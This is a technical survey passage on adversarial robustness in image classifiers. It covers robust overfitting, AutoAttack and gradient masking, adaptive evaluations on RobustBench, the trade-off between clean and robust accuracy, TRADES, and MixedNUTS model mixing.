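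### Robust overfitting

Longer training rarely makes ordinary image classifiers worse on new pictures, but *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (Rice, Wong and Kolter, 2020) found that it does make adversarially trained ones worse. The table compares each network's best robust accuracy during training with its average over the last five epochs, measured with PGD on test pictures.

| Dataset | Budget | Best | Final |
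|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 56.8% | 48.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2, 128/255 | 71.6% | 68.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 28.1% | 21.4% |
| ImageNet | ℓ∞, 4/255 | 37.3% | 14.5% |

The CIFAR-10 peak came shortly after the first drop in the learning rate, at epoch 100 of 200. Smoother learning-rate schedules gave smoother curves, but the decline remained and the peak was lower. Wider networks had higher peaks but still declined afterwards. *Subspace Adversarial Training* (2021) reports that the decline also occurs under AutoAttack, a stronger attack, with accuracy on CIFAR-10 falling from 47.3% to 41.1%.

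The clearest symptom in the logs is a widening gap between accuracy under attack on training pictures and on test pictures. *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* (2020) describes a CIFAR-10 network that reached its best test result at epoch 103. By epoch 200, it resisted attacks on 84% of its training pictures but only 43% of the test pictures.

Researchers have not settled on a single cause. *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) gives two possible causes from earlier experiments. The network may memorise training pictures that it cannot classify robustly in any general way, or the loss landscape may be sharp, so that a small change in the weights raises the loss steeply. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) found that networks rely increasingly on features shared by several categories until the best checkpoint,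 then shift towards features specific to one category. It also found that the decline was severe at large budgets and mild at 2/255.

A shortage of data probably contributes too. *Does Order Matter* (2026) cites theory in which robust learning needs far more labelled examples than ordinary learning, even for simple data. In *Data Augmentation Can Improve Robustness* (Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues, 2021), adding 500,000 pictures with machine-made labels to CIFAR-10 eliminated the decline.

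The two kinds of overfitting need separate remedies. Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that GradAlign prevented the sudden collapse, but robustness on test images still declined slightly in longer runs.

### What helps against robust overfitting

The simplest remedy is early stopping. Rice and colleagues set aside 1,000 of the CIFAR-10 training pictures, attacked them during training, and kept the weights that did best on them. A small residual network chosen this way had 53.1% robust accuracy on the test pictures, compared with 53.3% for the checkpoint that scored highest on those pictures. Without early stopping, penalties on large weights and stronger augmentation did no better than early stopping alone.

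Early stopping also showed that much of the apparent gain from newer training losses had come from comparing one method's best checkpoint with another's final one. Plain PGD training, stopped at its best point, reached 57.7% in a test where the published result for TRADES was 56.6%.

Weight averaging makes the exact stopping point matter less. In *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (2020), the averaged network reached higher robust accuracy than the ordinary weights and held it for about 25 epochs, while the ordinary weights peaked only briefly. In Pan and Yao's benchmark, adding averaging to PGD training raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 44.3% to 50.5% and lowered clean accuracy from 85.4% to 82.4%.

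Averaging the weights does not remove the overfitting, because the older, better weights gradually count for less in the average. Rebuffi and colleagues therefore combined averaging with CutMix, which replaces part of each picture with part of another. The robust accuracy of the averaged weights then kept rising until the end of training, and their best model reached 60.1% without extra pictures.

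Adversarial weight perturbation (AWP) perturbs the weights as well as the images. After the usual attack on a batch, the program moves the weights in the direction that raises the loss, by up to about 1% of each layer's size. It computes the weight update at that worse position, then undoes the move. This favours weights around which the loss stays low. On CIFAR-10, AWP raised the best robust accuracy under 20-step PGD from 52.8% to 55.4% and the final robust accuracy from 44.4% to 54.7%, and added about 8% to training time. These results support the idea that a sharp loss landscape contributes to the decline, but flatness alone is not enough. The early-stopped network had the flattest landscape of the methods compared but not the highest robust accuracy, because it had learned less from its training images.

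### When overfitting is harmless in theory

A network can sometimes fit its training data almost perfectly and still do well on new data, which theorists call benign overfitting. Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers*, proved that this can happen under attack too. In their model, a picture consists of several patches. One carries a signal of length s that reveals which of two categories the picture belongs to, and the others contain only random noise of strength σ. The attacker may change each patch by an ℓ2 distance of up to ε. After training, the robust error on new pictures satisfies

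```
robust error ≤ exp( −C · (s − ε)² / σ² )
```

where C is a constant. The bound depends on how much signal the attacker leaves. With a budget of half the signal's length, the exponent shrinks to a quarter of its value without an attack. Once ε reaches s, the attacker can erase the signal, and every classifier then has a robust error of at least 25%.

The theorem also requires enough training pictures, and halving the signal's strength quadruples the number needed. The transformer learns to concentrate on the patch with the signal at small budgets, but at moderate budgets it gives all patches nearly equal weight and behaves like a linear model, which needs a stronger signal or more pictures.

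The assumptions are far from ordinary practice. The network is a simplified transformer with one attention layer and a fixed output layer, the inner attack always finds the worst change, and every update uses the whole training set. The noise is unrelated to the category, whereas photographs of ships usually have water in the background. The number of values per patch must also grow at least as fast as the square of the number of training pictures. For CIFAR-10 that square is 2.5 billion, but a whole picture has only 3,072 values.

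Zhang and colleagues used at most 22 training examples in their synthetic experiments. They also tested real pictures, including some tests with a standard vision transformer, but added artificial noise to control the signal's strength. Nobody knows the value of s for an ordinary photograph, so practitioners cannot use the theorem to determine that a particular run is safe. Rice and colleagues' results on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet clearly show harmful overfitting.

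### What to log in every run

- After each epoch, log accuracy under ten-step PGD on at least 1,000 held-out pictures, and save the weights at each new best. In single-step training, stop or reset after a fall of 8 points. In multi-step training, stop when the figure has declined for several epochs after a drop in the learning rate, and go back to the best weights. With 1,000 pictures the standard error is about 1.6 points, so one small dip means little.
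- Log FGSM accuracy on the same pictures. Stop if it climbs while PGD accuracy falls.
- Log PGD accuracy on a sample of training pictures. If it keeps rising while the held-out figure falls, further epochs are doing harm.
- Log clean accuracy. If it jumps by several points in single-step training, run PGD before continuing.
- In single-step training, log the cosine between the FGSM and PGD directions every 50 batches. Pause if it falls steadily to about half its usual value.
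- At the end, run AutoAttack on pictures that played no part in training or in choosing the weights. Reject the run if the result is far below the PGD figure: one of Pan's collapsed networks kept a high PGD score on the held-out pictures although its robustness on the test pictures had gone.

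## Measuring how much robustness was gained

PGD checks during training can reveal a failing run, but evaluating the finished model requires stronger attacks, because any attack gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy. Certificates give a lower bound. For one small CIFAR-10 network on RobustBench, the lower bound is 32.24% and the upper bound is 32.64%, but the certified bound is often far too low for networks that weren't trained with certification in mind.

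Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) point out in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* that defending a defence means showing that no attack can break it, since a single working attack is enough to do so.

### The four attacks in AutoAttack

Until 2020, researchers mostly tested their own defences with PGD and chose its settings themselves. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) traced many inflated results to PGD's fixed step size and its cross-entropy loss. They replaced both, added two attacks of other kinds, and called the set AutoAttack.

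Auto-PGD (APGD), their version of PGD, starts with a step of twice the budget and shortens it as needed. In a run of 100 steps, it checks its progress eight times, first after step 22 and then at shrinking intervals. If fewer than three quarters of the moves since the last check raised the loss, or if the best loss has stalled, it halves the step and continues from the best picture found so far. This lets the attack search the whole permitted range before refining the best picture it has found. With a fixed step, the loss usually stops rising after a few iterations, so even a 1,000-step PGD test is not necessarily a strong attack.

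The gradient of cross-entropy vanishes when a network is very confident. Suppose the correct category's score is 20 above the runner-up's. The runner-up then has a probability of about two in a billion, which still gives a usable gradient. Multiplying every score by ten changes none of the network's answers, but the gap becomes 200 and the probability falls to about 10^−87. That is too small for the 32-bit numbers usually used, so the computer rounds it to zero and PGD has no direction to follow.

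Croce and Hein found a published CIFAR-10 network in this state. Its gradient was zero for almost every pixel value, and APGD with cross-entropy lowered its accuracy only from 81.3% to 79.7%, while the full AutoAttack lowered it to 40.2%. Dividing the network's scores by a constant also made ordinary PGD far more effective.

Their alternative is the difference of logits ratio (DLR), where "logits" are the scores before the softmax:

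```
DLR = −(z_correct − z_wrong) / (z_first − z_third)
```

Here z_wrong is the highest score of any wrong category, and z_first and z_third are the highest and third-highest scores overall. If the correct category scores 8 and the next two score 5 and 2, the loss is −3/6, or −0.5. Multiplying all the scores by ten or adding a constant to each leaves the loss at −0.5. The loss becomes positive only when a wrong category scores higher than the correct one.

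AutoAttack runs four attacks in sequence, each on the pictures that survived the ones before:

- APGD with cross-entropy makes one run of 100 steps towards any wrong answer.
- APGD with a targeted form of DLR makes nine runs, each towards one of the nine wrong categories that scored highest on the original picture.
- FAB looks for the smallest change that would carry the picture into each of those nine categories. The attack succeeds if that change fits the budget.
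- Square Attack changes random square patches, keeps the changes that help, and may query the model 5,000 times. It uses no gradients, so a defence cannot stop it by hiding them.

A picture counts as robust only if all four attacks fail. The step size adjusts automatically, the DLR loss doesn't depend on the scale of the scores, and Croce and Hein fixed the remaining settings for all models, datasets and norms. The user supplies only the model, the pictures and the budget, so researchers testing their own defence don't choose the settings that make the attacks stronger or weaker.

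Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 deterministic models from recent papers. Robust accuracy was lower than reported for 48 of the models, by more than 10 points for 13 and by more than 30 points for eight. It was 0.03 points higher for the remaining model, which had originally been tested with 180 restarts of a 200-step PGD. Several defences with claims of record robustness scored below the 2017 network of Mądry and colleagues, including one that fell from a reported 68.7% to 36.5%. The most robust models all used variations on adversarial training.

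The new loss accounted for more of the drop than the new step size. Across the 43 ℓ∞ models, average robust accuracy was 54.8% under the best version of PGD with cross-entropy, 54.0% under APGD with the same loss, and 48.5% under APGD with DLR.

The set also needs different kinds of attack, because their relative strength varies between models. On one network with 93.5% clean accuracy, APGD with cross-entropy reduced accuracy only to 89.5%, while the targeted DLR attack reduced it to zero. On other models, FAB and Square Attack each fell more than 50 points short of the best result. The targeted DLR attack was never more than 12 points from the best result, but on MNIST the gradient-free Square Attack was usually stronger.

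Croce and colleagues needed 11.8 hours on one V100 graphics processor for a full run on a mid-sized robust CIFAR-10 network. Less robust networks take less time because each image is dropped once an attack on it succeeds. Randomness in the attacks has little effect on the scores, which had a standard deviation of at most 0.02 points across four random seeds.

### Gradient masking and its warning signs

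Gradient masking occurs in catastrophic overfitting, but it can also come from vanishing cross-entropy gradients. Athalye and colleagues studied defences whose design inevitably masks gradients, and sorted them by what happens to the gradient.

In some defences the gradient is missing or wrong. For example, a defence might round each brightness value to one of 16 levels before classifying the picture. A slight change to a pixel usually leaves its rounded value the same, so the gradient is zero. Because the rounded picture still looks much like the original, an attacker can compute the network's output with the rounding in place, then compute the gradient as if the rounding had left every value unchanged. Athalye and colleagues call this backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). The resulting gradient is slightly off, but it is good enough for an attack that takes many steps.

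Other defences transform the picture at random, so the gradient differs from one run to the next. The attacker averages the gradient over many random draws, a method known as expectation over transformation (EOT). A last group of defences passes the picture through many rounds of computation before classifying it, which makes the gradient vanish or explode. Against these, the attacker searches only among pictures that those rounds would leave unchanged, and so doesn't need to differentiate through them.

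Athalye and colleagues tried these methods on nine defences accepted at the machine-learning conference ICLR 2018, all of which had claimed robustness to white-box attacks. Seven relied on masked gradients. Within the papers' chosen budgets, the attacks reduced accuracy to 0% for four of the seven, to 5% and 9% for two more, and to 55% for the last, a defence for MNIST.

Both defences that did not rely on gradient masking were forms of adversarial training. The one by Mądry and colleagues kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a perturbation budget of 0.031, about 8/255, and the attacks did not disprove any of its paper's claims. The other kept only 15% at half that budget, so a defence can avoid gradient masking and still not be robust.

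Athalye and colleagues list five signs that a test has run into masking:

- A single-step attack succeeds more often than a many-step one, which has probably got stuck.
- A black-box attack beats a white-box attack, although the white-box attacker has all the same information and more.
- Random sampling, with 100,000 or more tries per picture, finds adversarial examples where gradient attacks find none.
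- A larger budget does not make the attack more successful.
- An attack with an unlimited budget still fails on some pictures.

The last two take little work to check. A budget of 128/255 is enough to turn every CIFAR-10 picture the same uniform grey, and the classifier must then give them all the same label, which is right for one picture in ten. If an attack at that budget leaves accuracy above 10%, it has missed adversarial examples, and its result at 8/255 is unreliable too. Passing all five checks is weaker evidence than failing one, because the signs may not cover every case of masking, as Athalye and colleagues warn.

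### Attacks designed for one defence

AutoAttack runs the same set of attacks on every model, so it can overestimate the robustness of a defence with an unusual component. An adaptive attack is designed to get around a particular defence, which takes time and skill and can't be standardised. RobustBench therefore runs AutoAttack on all its entries, invites outsiders to submit adaptive evaluations, and lists the lowest known robust accuracy for each model.

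It also excludes three kinds of model for which AutoAttack is unreliable: those whose gradients are mostly zero, those with random components, and those that solve an optimisation problem to classify each picture. Croce and colleagues accept that this may bias the benchmark against some lines of research, but they preferred that to listing scores they could not trust.

One entry, k-Winners-Take-All (2020), met these rules, but AutoAttack still overestimated its robustness. The defence keeps only the largest activations in each layer and sets the others to zero. Its paper reported 52.4% robust accuracy. AutoAttack reduced this to 18.50%, but FAB did not fool the network on any picture, and the best gradient attack alone reduced accuracy only to 32.3%. Square Attack caused most of the further drop, which is the second warning sign above. When Croce and colleagues ran Square Attack with 30 restarts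 instead of one, accuracy fell to 7.40%. In a separate adaptive test of the same defence on another network, accuracy fell to 0.16%.

After this case, Croce and colleagues added a warning to AutoAttack that appears whenever Square Attack lowers robust accuracy more than 0.2 points below the level the gradient attacks reached.

The RobustBench warning misses some inflated scores. MeanSparse (2024) modifies an adversarially trained network by suppressing small deviations of its internal features from their averages. Added to the leading CIFAR-10 model, it raised the AutoAttack score from 73.71% to 75.28%, but an adaptive test with APGD and BPDA lowered the score to 73.10%. RobustBench shows no warning for this model. The table gives two more cases of MeanSparse and one of a defence that attaches a differential-equation layer (a neural ODE) to an existing robust network. For the neural ODE,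 the attacker made adversarial examples on the original network and transferred them to the defended one.

| Addition to a robust network | Dataset | Original network | With addition, AutoAttack | With addition, adaptive test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse, on the leading model | CIFAR-10 | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| MeanSparse, on another model | CIFAR-10 | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| MeanSparse | CIFAR-100 | 42.66% | 44.78% | 42.25% |
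| Neural ODE layer | CIFAR-10 | 66.56% | 71.28% | 64.20% |

In all four cases, the add-on appeared to help under AutoAttack but did not improve the network under the adaptive test. If an add-on raises a robust network's score by a point or two, that gain should therefore not be counted as added robustness until someone has attacked the add-on itself.

More suggestive evidence of robustness can also mislead, as it did with "Ensemble everything everywhere", a defence from 2024. This defence classifies several resolutions of a picture at once and combines predictions from different layers of the network. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) found that gradient masking had distorted the original test and that the defence was less robust than claimed. The defence's AutoAttack score had been high but not implausible. Attacks on it had also produced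 changes that people could recognise as features of the target category, which usually indicates a robust model and suggested that the attacks had usable gradients. The paper compares the case to ME-Net, an earlier defence where attacks also produced interpretable changes. Croce and Hein had already cut ME-Net's best score from a reported 52.8% to 26.3%.

### The gains so far

Adversarial training has done better in these tests than any other approach. An ordinary CIFAR-10 network on RobustBench has 94.78% clean accuracy and 0% robust accuracy at 8/255. The table shows robust accuracy from the first strong result to the current leader.

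| Year | What was new | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | PGD training (Mądry and colleagues) | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| 2019 | The TRADES loss (tested at 7.9/255) | 84.92% | 53.08% |
| 2019 | Extra pictures with machine-made labels | 89.69% | 59.53% |
| 2020 | A much larger network, also with extra pictures | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| 2021 | Stronger augmentation | 92.23% | 66.56% |
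| 2023 | 50 million artificial pictures | 93.25% | 70.69% |
| 2024 | 300 million artificial pictures | 93.68% | 73.71% |

The score rose by almost 22 points between 2018 and 2020, and by about 8 over the next four years. RobustBench entries that mention no added training images reach about 58%, and Rebuffi and colleagues reached 60.1% without them. So roughly half of the 30 points gained since 2018 depended on data from outside CIFAR-10, though the networks also grew over the same period.

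A score of 73.71% means that an attacker with full knowledge of the model can get a wrong answer on about 26 of every 100 pictures. The model misclassifies about six of those without any attack, so the attacker succeeds on about 20 of the 94 pictures that the model would otherwise get right. Bartoldson and colleagues, who trained the model, expect scores to level off near 90%.

The leading CIFAR-100 model was also trained with 50 million synthetic images. According to RobustBench, it has 75.22% clean and 42.66% robust accuracy at the same budget, so an attacker can overturn more than two fifths of its correct answers, compared with about a fifth for the CIFAR-10 leader.

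On ImageNet, where the budget is 4/255, an ordinary ResNet-50 has 76.52% clean accuracy and 0% robust accuracy, according to the list that the RobustBench team publishes on PyPI. The top model on the list, a Swin-L transformer from *MIMIR* (2023), has 78.62% and 59.68%. It was first trained to fill in hidden parts of pictures and then trained adversarially. Transformers are hard to train adversarially from scratch, and *MIMIR* cites an earlier attempt that stayed below 30% robust accuracy. In 2018, Athalye and colleagues noted that adversarial training had proved difficult at ImageNet's scale.

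The CIFAR-10 list has no entries from 2025 or 2026, so its top score may not be the best result. *A combination of noise and bilateral filters* (Stalder, Grewe and colleagues, 2026) reports a higher one. Its method adds random noise to each picture, smooths the picture repeatedly with an edge-preserving filter, and passes the result to an adversarially trained network. The best model reaches 74.32% under standard AutoAttack, with 90.12% clean accuracy. But the noise makes the model random, so it falls outside RobustBench's rules. Under the version of AutoAttack that averages over the randomness, it scores 73.00%, slightly below the leader.

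The same pattern appears in their smaller networks. For one WideResNet-28-10, the noise and filters raised robust accuracy from 64.4% to 73.1% under standard AutoAttack, but only to 70.9% under the averaging version. Stalder and colleagues suspect that the filter masks some gradients. Under an attack they built to bypass this masking, the networks with noise and filters still did better than those without. Part of the gain is therefore probably real, and the noise and filters look most useful for getting a smaller network close to the record. The 73.00% may still fall, because an outside team has more reason than the designers to search for a stronger attack.

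### Telling a gain from noise

Even a perfect attack would give an uncertain score, because the test pictures are only a sample of the pictures a classifier might meet. If a model withstands the attack on a share p of n test pictures, the standard error of that share is

```
standard error = √( p · (1 − p) / n )
```

For the CIFAR-10 leader, p is 0.7371 and n is 10,000, so the standard error is 0.0044, or about 0.4 points. A 95% range extends about twice that far in each direction, from 72.8% to 74.6%. With 1,000 test pictures, the standard error would be 1.4 points and the range would be more than five points wide.

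ImageNet scores are less certain than CIFAR-10 scores. RobustBench uses 5,000 of the 50,000 validation pictures, because attacking all of them would take too long, which gives a standard error of 0.7 points. *MIMIR*'s Swin-L leads the next model by 0.12 points, or six pictures. The next model, a Swin-L trained with the recipe described earlier, scores 59.56% on RobustBench but scored 62.3% on a sample of 1,000 pictures. Chance in the choice of pictures could easily account for the 2.7-point difference.

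Comparing two models on the same pictures is more precise than their separate ranges suggest, because many pictures are easy for both models or hard for both. Only the pictures on which exactly one model withstands the attack affect the difference between their scores. If there are 600 of these in a test of 10,000, the standard error of the difference is about √600, or 24 pictures, which is 0.24 percentage points. If there are 2,000, it is 0.45 points.

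MeanSparse's adaptive score is 0.61 points, or 61 pictures, below that of the network it modifies. That gap would be 2.5 standard errors in the first case, which is fairly good evidence of a real loss, but only 1.4 in the second, which is not. Papers seldom publish the number of disagreements, but anyone with both models can count them. Without the count, it is safer to treat the two scores as independent and disregard any gap on CIFAR-10 smaller than about 1.2 points.

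This calculation does not account for random variation between training runs. Most leaderboard entries are single networks, and training the same recipe with another random seed would give a somewhat different score. Stalder and colleagues did not have the resources to repeat their large runs. When they retrained published recipes with the same settings, they got slightly lower scores than the originals and could not identify why. A one-point difference between two recipes is convincing only if it recurs over several runs of each.

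## The loss of accuracy on ordinary images

The leading CIFAR-10 model on RobustBench has a clean accuracy 5.8 percentage points below that of the best published ordinary model, which reaches 99.50%. It is only 1.1 points below the ordinary network listed on RobustBench, but that network is much smaller and, unlike the leader, was trained without extra images.

### Robust models beside ordinary ones

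In VanillaBench, released in July 2026, Bunzel made this comparison for 186 RobustBench models, using several baselines. The table shows how many percentage points lower the robust models' clean accuracy is on average.

| Test | Models | Against the best ordinary model | Against the median ordinary model | Against a matched architecture | Exact matches only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 98 | 12.0 | 11.4 | 7.6 | 7.9 |
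| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 20 | 7.7 | 7.1 | 3.5 | 4.0 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 38 | 29.5 | 24.3 | 17.5 | 14.0 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 30 | 17.9 | 9.5 | 8.5 | 8.5 |

The best ordinary model is the right baseline for someone free to use any classifier. An ordinary model with the same architecture as the robust one comes closer to isolating the effect of adversarial training, since the best model may be more accurate because of a better design or more data. Only two robust models beat their matched baseline, each by 0.4 points.

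About half of the matches (94 of 184) use a related architecture, because Bunzel found no published ordinary accuracy for the exact one. At least one substitution seems to have gone wrong. Bunzel substitutes WideResNet-40-8, which has an accuracy of 95.34% on CIFAR-10, for the larger WideResNet-70-16. The top CIFAR-100 model scores 75.13%, which Bunzel lists as 20.21 points below its baseline, so that baseline is also 95.34%. But an ordinary WideResNet-28-10 reaches only 80.75% on CIFAR-100, so the baseline probably comes from CIFAR-10. The 14.0-point loss from exact matches is a safer estimate than 17.5, although it is based on only ten models.

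The averages also include some poor defences. Four of the 98 CIFAR-10 models have less than 2% robust accuracy, so they lost clean accuracy and gained almost no robustness. The ten most robust models in each test lose less clean accuracy than the average, trailing the median ordinary model trained without extra data by 5.1 points on CIFAR-10, 15.1 on CIFAR-100 and 4.6 on ImageNet.

In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) trained the same CIFAR-10 network with different ℓ∞ budgets, so their results share a baseline. Clean accuracy was 92.2% with ordinary training, 89.6% at a budget of 2/255, 86.5% at 4/255 and 79.6% at 8/255. Using clean images for half of each batch raised clean accuracy at 8/255 to 84.7%, but robust accuracy fell from 41.9% to 37.6%.

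Adversarial training can improve accuracy on ordinary images when training images are scarce. It did so on small subsets of MNIST, presumably because the attacked digits worked as extra data, but the advantage disappeared as the training set grew.

### A problem where the loss is unavoidable

Tsipras and colleagues also built an artificial problem in which no classifier can do well on both measures. Each example belongs to category +1 or −1 with equal probability. It has one strong feature, which equals the category 95% of the time and its opposite otherwise. It also has d weak features, each a random number from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centred on η for category +1 and −η for category −1.

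If d is 10,000 and η is 0.03, the sign of a single weak feature matches the category only 51.2% of the time. Averaging all 10,000 features reduces the noise to 0.01 but leaves the centre at 0.03, so the sign of the average matches the category 99.9% of the time.

An attacker who can change every feature by 0.06 can move the centre from 0.03 to −0.03, which makes the average wrong 99.9% of the time. The same attacker cannot reverse the sign of the strong feature, because that takes a change of more than 1. A classifier that uses only the strong feature therefore has 95% accuracy with or without the attack.

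Finding a better way to combine the features does not help. In 5% of clean examples the strong feature is wrong, and the weak features nearly always disagree with it. A classifier can exceed 95% clean accuracy only by following the weak features in some of these cases. But the attack produces the same disagreement in about 95% of examples, where the strong feature is right, and the classifier cannot distinguish the two cases.

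To reach 99% clean accuracy, a classifier must follow the weak features in at least four fifths of the disagreements. Under attack, it is then right on at most a fifth of that 95%, or 19% of all examples. In general, any classifier with a clean error of δ has a robust accuracy of at most 19δ, however much training data it has.

### Whether photographs are like the artificial problem

The argument holds only if an attacker can make images from different categories look alike. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, replied that real image categories are too far apart for that. They measured the ℓ∞ distance from each CIFAR-10 training picture to the nearest one in another category. The smallest distance was 0.212 of the brightness range, nearly seven times the usual budget. After setting aside a few duplicated or very noisy pictures, they also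 found gaps of more than twice the budget in three other datasets.

If pictures from different categories are always at least 2r apart, a perfect classifier exists for any budget below r. It chooses the category containing the picture nearest to the input. If an attacker moves a picture of a cat by less than r, the original picture is still less than r away and every picture of a dog is more than r away, so the answer remains "cat". For CIFAR-10, r would be 0.106, more than three times the budget.

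This classifier measures the distance to every possible picture of a cat, but CIFAR-10 supplies only 5,000 for training. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they measured particular datasets, and that similar pictures from different categories may exist but be rare. Bartoldson and colleagues also found that some changes within 8/255 alter what people see in a picture, a possibility that distances between unaltered photographs do not rule out.

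Yang and colleagues attribute the loss to poor generalisation. Their PGD-trained CIFAR-10 network correctly classified 99.8% of the clean training pictures but 83.5% of the clean test pictures, a gap of 16.3 points, compared with 6.2 points after ordinary training. The adversarially trained network also resisted attacks on about 93% of its training pictures, so it could be both accurate and resistant to attack on pictures it had already seen.

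They then added dropout, which switches off random units during training. With TRADES, this raised robust accuracy under ten-step PGD from 48.6% to 52.3% and clean accuracy slightly. With plain PGD training, clean accuracy rose by 1.7 points and robust accuracy fell by 0.4. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) also argues that the difficulty lies in learning robust classifiers that generalise, and stresses the amount of training data. The leaderboard results fit this explanation. Since 2019, larger networks and extra training images have raised both clean and robust accuracy, so at least part of the early loss was avoidable.

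*On the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Geometric Accuracy in Adversarial Training* (Morris, Murray and Stinson, October 2026) approaches the dispute through geometry, for two categories and classifiers whose boundary can take any shape. It compares the best robust classifier with the Bayes classifier, which makes the fewest possible errors on clean data. The paper proves that the distance between the two is at most a constant times √ε, or a constant times ε if the Bayes classifier's boundary is smooth. Cutting the budget ε to a quarter therefore halves the first bound and quarters the second.

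"Accuracy" in this theorem means that distance, not the share of pictures classified correctly. The theorem limits how far any picture that one classifier assigns to a category can be from the nearest picture that the other assigns to it. A large share of the data can still lie within a short distance of a boundary. In the artificial problem above, 99.9% of the examples lie within 0.06 of the boundary where the average of the weak features is zero.

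Morris and colleagues describe the impossibility result of Tsipras and colleagues as one about linear classifiers, but it covers all classifiers. The two theorems do not conflict, because the one by Morris and colleagues assumes data that vary continuously, and the strong feature in Tsipras and colleagues' data takes only two values.

The new bound also doesn't give the percentage of accuracy a real network would lose. Its constant typically grows with the number of values in a picture. The version for finite training data needs on the order of ε^(−1.5d) examples or more, where d is now that number of values. For a CIFAR-10 picture at 8/255, this is over 10^6,900 examples. The theorem is good evidence that robustness need not distort an ideal classifier much when the budget is small, but it does not show how to train one. For photographs, the loss looks more like a result of limited data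 and training methods than a mathematical necessity, though it is still likely in models trained today.

### Choosing the balance with TRADES

TRADES lets the person training a network choose how much clean accuracy to give up. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, start by splitting the robust error into two parts. One is the share of pictures that the network gets wrong without any attack. The other, the boundary error, is the share that it gets right but an attacker can overturn. The loss has a term for each:

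```
loss = L(θ, x, y) + β · max over δ in S of KL( p(x + δ) ‖ p(x) )
```

Here p(x) is the network's list of probabilities for picture x. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much two such lists differ and is zero when they are the same. The original paper uses 1/λ for the weight and cross-entropy in both terms, while *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) gives the form with β and KL.

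Suppose a network gives "cat" 90% and "dog" 10% on a clean picture of a cat, and 60% and 40% after the attack. The first term is 0.11 and the divergence is 0.31. With β = 1 the penalty makes up about three quarters of the loss, and with β = 6 about 95%. A high β therefore favors a network whose answers change little under attack, even if somewhat fewer of them are correct.

The inner attack must start from a picture with a small random change, because at the unaltered picture the two lists are identical and the gradient is zero. The penalty doesn't use the label, so it can also be computed on unlabelled pictures.

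Zhang and colleagues trained a small residual network on CIFAR-10 with different weights and tested it with 20-step PGD. The last column below, calculated here from their results, shows what share of pictures attackers would have to alter before a row had higher overall accuracy than the row above it.

| β | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Break-even share of attacked pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
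| 0.1 | 91.3% | 26.5% | – |
| 0.4 | 87.9% | 41.5% | 19% |
| 1 | 87.0% | 44.7% | 22% |
| 2 | 85.2% | 48.2% | 34% |
| 3 | 83.8% | 49.7% | 49% |
| 4 | 82.9% | 50.3% | 61% |
| 5 | 81.7% | 50.6% | 75% |

Going from 2 to 3, for example, lowers clean accuracy by 1.40 points and raises robust accuracy by 1.45 points, so it is worthwhile only if at least about half of the pictures are under attack, assuming all mistakes are equally harmful. If a mistake under attack were ten times as harmful, the break-even share would be about 9%. The shares for the last two steps are rough, because those steps add only 0.6 and 0.4 points of robust accuracy, and results varied between runs by about 0.2 to 0.3 points.

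The trade-off between clean and robust accuracy depends on the network and the data. In a larger CIFAR-10 network, raising β from 1 to 6 lowered clean accuracy from 88.6% to 84.9% and raised robust accuracy from 49.1% to 56.6%. On MNIST, with a perturbation budget of 0.1, raising β from 0.1 to 5 lowered clean accuracy by only a quarter of a point and raised robust accuracy by 4.6 points.

### Combining a robust network with an ordinary one

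Changing β means training a new network. Bai, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *MixedNUTS*, instead combine two finished networks by averaging their probabilities:

```
p(x) = (1 − α) · p_ordinary(x) + α · p_robust(x),   with α between 1/2 and 1
```

They first round the ordinary network's output so that its chosen category gets 100%. The mixture then always gives the robust network's answer if that network's top probability leads the next by at least (1 − α)/α, where α is the robust network's weight in the mixture. With α = 0.8, the required lead is 25 percentage points. Suppose the ordinary network answers "dog" and the robust one gives "cat" 70% and "dog" 20%. The mixture gives "cat" 56% and "dog" 36%, so it answers "cat". If the robust network instead gives "cat" 55% and "dog" 35%, its lead is only 20 points, and the mixture answers "dog" by 48% to 44%.

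This works because robust networks tend to be more confident when they are right than when they are wrong, even under attack. When the robust network misclassifies a clean image, its top class usually scores only slightly above the next, so the ordinary network can correct the error. On an attacked image, the ordinary network is usually wrong, but the robust network overrides it when confident.

MixedNUTS strengthens this effect by transforming the robust network's scores before the softmax, which widens large leads and shrinks small ones. Choosing the transformation's three settings and α requires an attack on 1,000 pictures, which takes one to three hours on a graphics processor, and then a search that takes under ten seconds on a laptop. The table shows the results under an adapted version of AutoAttack.

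| Dataset | Robust network, clean / robust | Ordinary network, clean | Mixture, clean / robust | Extra computation over the robust network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 93.27% / 71.07% | 98.50% | 95.19% / 69.71% | 25% |
| CIFAR-100 | 75.22% / 42.67% | 91.38% | 83.08% / 41.80% | 39% |
| ImageNet | 78.92% / 59.56% | 86.18% | 81.48% / 58.50% | 101% |

The mixture helps most on CIFAR-100, where it recovers nearly half of the gap in clean accuracy between the two networks and loses less than one point of robust accuracy. On CIFAR-10 it recovers just over a third of the gap.

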